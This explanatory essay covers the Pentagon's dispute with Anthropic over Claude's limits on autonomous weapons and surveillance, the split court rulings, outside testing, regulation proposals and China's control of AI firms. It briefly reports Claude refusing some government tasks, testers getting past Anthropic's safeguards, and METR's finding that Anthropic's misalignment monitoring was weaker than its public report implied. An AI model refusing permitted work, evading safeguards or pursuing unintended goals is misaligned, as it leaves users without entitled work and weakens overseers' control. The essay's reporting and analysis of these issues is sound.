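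In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also said that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI.

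A disputed conversation, which may have been a misunderstanding, had also damaged trust between Anthropic and the Pentagon. An Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's role in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but officials later cited the executive's question as a reason for concern.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct private production for national defense.

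A government can safely exclude a supplier that it can replace, but it would want to compel one it considers essential to cooperate. If mergers left the United States with a single frontier developer, the Pentagon would have less reason to exclude that company and more reason to force it to cooperate.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. Trump's order to federal agencies came the next afternoon and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense.

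OpenAI said its agreement with the Pentagon, announced the same day, also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, though the company accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. In the contract language OpenAI published, the limit on autonomous weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater". A limit tied to existing Pentagon policy gives a company less protection than a limit the company sets itself, because the Pentagon can change its policy.

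Talks with Anthropic continued even then. On March 4, the day the company received formal notice that it was a risk to national security, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

### The government's case

The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights, because they answer to voters and a software company does not. The Pentagon also denied wanting what Anthropic feared. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a spokesperson said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about those uses than about whether a supplier could enforce its own definition of them.

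Anthropic offered to consider exceptions, but the Pentagon's negotiator says this would have meant calling the company in real time for permission. A commander could not easily wait for an answer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government or refuse its business, but argues that a supplier essential to a mission creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

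The worry is also reasonable because a developer can train an AI model to refuse certain requests, while a missile will launch whether or not its manufacturer approves of the target. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during oral argument in May.

That uncertainty applies to other AI companies too. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Anthropic also showed that it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version first. The Pentagon could have avoided the restrictions more simply by buying from another company. The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon chose a rarely used national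 security law over ordinary procurement channels.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on March 9 because the government had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures at issue in the California case within weeks, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In the Washington case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25.

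| | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Evidence of a risk to the military | None specific to Anthropic except a lack of "trust" | Built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users |
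| Result | Measures unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

The courts disagreed partly because of the difference between "adversary" and "any person," but they also read the history differently. The appeals court relied on incidents in which Claude had refused government tasks. Lin examined one of these, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which Anthropic then helped adapt to the agency's work.

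Lin gave particular weight to the government's conduct. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential days before he declared it a danger. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, officials discussed using it in sensitive work, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to do so. Lin concluded that officials who truly feared sabotage would not have behaved this way. This reasoning is persuasive about the government's motive, but a government might accept a risky supplier for one purpose and reject it for another.

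The Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic challenged the designation and lost. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the appeals court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "spectacular overreach" at the May argument (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

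On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own supply chain but cannot stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

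### Would another company refuse?

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but the ban on dealing with contractors threatened much more of its revenue. More than a hundred corporate customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A large private market therefore protects a company from government pressure only if the government cannot also put pressure on its private customers.

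The appeals ruling keeps some of that pressure in place. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers are advising contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA, a technology trade association, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic warns in its petition that other American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA and Anthropic have an interest in the outcome, but the lawyers' advice suggests that the effect on contractors is real.

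The appeals court treated restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude as evidence of risk, which gives other developers that want military contracts a reason to rely on written terms instead. But Anthropic could not enforce its written terms because it could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Written terms may therefore carry less legal risk than trained restrictions while also doing less for safety.

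Companies may also decide to object quietly. In its memo justifying the designation, the Pentagon said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin's ruling protects public criticism, but a company that speaks out would still risk losing months of business before a court could help it. If it negotiated in private, other developers and the public would not learn why it thought a model was unsafe for a particular use.

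The episode also gave companies some reasons to hold firm. Anthropic kept its two limits and remained in business, and the government soon wanted its newest model. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But a smaller company with a weaker product might not have recovered. This administration's hostility to Anthropic also went beyond the contract, and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". A developer with better political connections might be able to keep the same limits without a fight.

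### What can outside testers see?

Government testers in the United States see what developers agree to show them. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US government's testing office access to major models before and after release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that American testers had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic gave American and British testers early versions of its safeguards, and redesigned part of the system after the testers found a way around it.

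These cases show that voluntary access can work when a developer wants help. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if testers recommended a long delay. Neither agreement let the government stop a release, and the access program that Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary too. The European Commission has stronger powers but has hardly had time to use them. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself, and fine the model's developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

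Private reviewers can be blunter than governments. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

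The overall verdict of low risk is less comforting than it might sound. If the risk is low because the models' ability is limited, it could rise with each more capable model, even if nothing else gets worse. METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, left out of the public version by Anthropic, suggesting that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Readers of the public report alone could not have reached that conclusion.

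Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic that access. But it could refuse next time, and METR cannot require the company to fix anything.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei has called for giving the government some of the powers it lacks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

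David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge echoes the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A large developer can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new one can. A waiting period could also protect the leading developers, because a newcomer that made a sudden advance would have to wait while the leaders caught up.

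But several parts of Amodei's plan would burden his own company. Anthropic is a frontier developer, so the government could block its training too. Chinese models are about seven months behind on average, so a delay of 60 to 90 days would use up roughly a third of the American lead unless Chinese progress also slowed. A company interested only in keeping out small rivals could have asked for something less burdensome to itself. Amodei may still gain from the plan overall, but a plan that benefits a company can also reduce risk.

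Whether the proposal led to capture would depend partly on who employs the evaluators. Boeing's own employees certified the 737 MAX on the government's behalf. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which limits how long they can stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to its staff. If AI developers chose and paid their evaluators, the arrangement would be closer to Boeing's.

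The dispute with the Pentagon suggests an opposite danger, that a government able to block training could use that power against a developer that criticized it or refused a contract. An AI regulator would therefore need to be independent of both the officials who buy AI and the companies that sell it. It would also help if the regulator had to publish its reasons and a court could review them quickly.

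### Does talk of a race lower safety standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the supposed arms race with China has already weakened American standards. They start from the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who helped develop the atomic bomb and later became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr asked how safe a technology must be before society accepts it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in everyday life, and a design target far below that.

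Starr argues that experts in a democracy should estimate the risks and leave elected bodies and regulators to decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West say the United States largely followed this approach even while racing the Soviet Union. They argue that AI companies and safety organizations have now taken over the decision, citing competition with China and speculative dangers to human survival. They also object that these groups have borrowed terms such as "safety case", an engineer's documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and made them less demanding. If the military then adopts models that would fail its usual safety standards, it could become weaker than its rival.

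Nuclear power plants came under strict rules, but the weapons race also led the United States to accept serious risks. It tested bombs in the open air until 1963, exposing soldiers and civilians to fallout. This supports the claim that races lower safety standards, but weakens the claim that the Cold War was an exception.

A better reply is that Starr's method requires numbers that nobody has. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because they have tested thousands of valves under known conditions. A general-purpose model does so many different things that no one can yet calculate its yearly chance of killing someone. On this view, the newer evaluations are an imperfect substitute for that calculation, and adopting them does not lower an existing threshold. Waiting also has a downside if a rival deploys a less safe system first.

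This reply works better for a chatbot than for a weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that the military should not use a model for a task if nobody can show that it meets the military's standard. A narrow use, such as identifying vehicles in photographs, can also be tested repeatedly in a way that a general-purpose model as a whole cannot.

The Anthropic dispute supports half of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument. In his January memo on AI, Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", and the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop a limit that the company considered necessary for safety. But Khlaaf and Myers West put most of the blame on the technologists, whereas here the pressure came from the Pentagon and Anthropic resisted it.

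### How China controls its AI companies

Beijing has more ways to control AI companies than Washington does, and many of them require no contract. A 2017 law requires all organizations to support the state's intelligence work. The government can also keep an engineer from leaving the country or refuse to register a chatbot. It can also take a small stake with unusual rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

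The closest Chinese parallel to the Anthropic case involved finance rather than AI. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later they stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which would have been the largest in the world at the time. The government fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April, and Ma largely disappeared from public life. As in the American dispute, the government had reasons to act besides the criticism, since Ant's lending carried real financial risks.

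The companies differed mainly in what they could do next. Anthropic sued, won in one court, and obtained government memos and emails that are now public. Ant accepted a restructuring supervised by the central bank, and outsiders still have to guess how much Ma's speech mattered.

China's government also depends on its companies, though it has more of them to choose from. It can punish any single company but may still need the industry's confidence. Its campaign against technology firms helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in market value and discouraged investment. In February 2025 Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with private business leaders, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and promised them support.

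Political control can also interfere with good engineering. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Persistent technical problems forced the company to return to Nvidia's chips, which delayed the model. Similar pressure could lead a developer to shorten its safety tests to meet a political deadline, just as the railway ministry rushed unvetted signals into service before the Wenzhou crash.

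These powers would probably let Beijing stop a dangerous model faster than Washington could. But officials would have to hear about the danger in time and recognize it, and a company that fears punishment has a reason to delay bad news. No leading Chinese developer has publicly fought its own military over a safety limit, as Anthropic did. Some may object in private, where other companies can't learn from their reasons.
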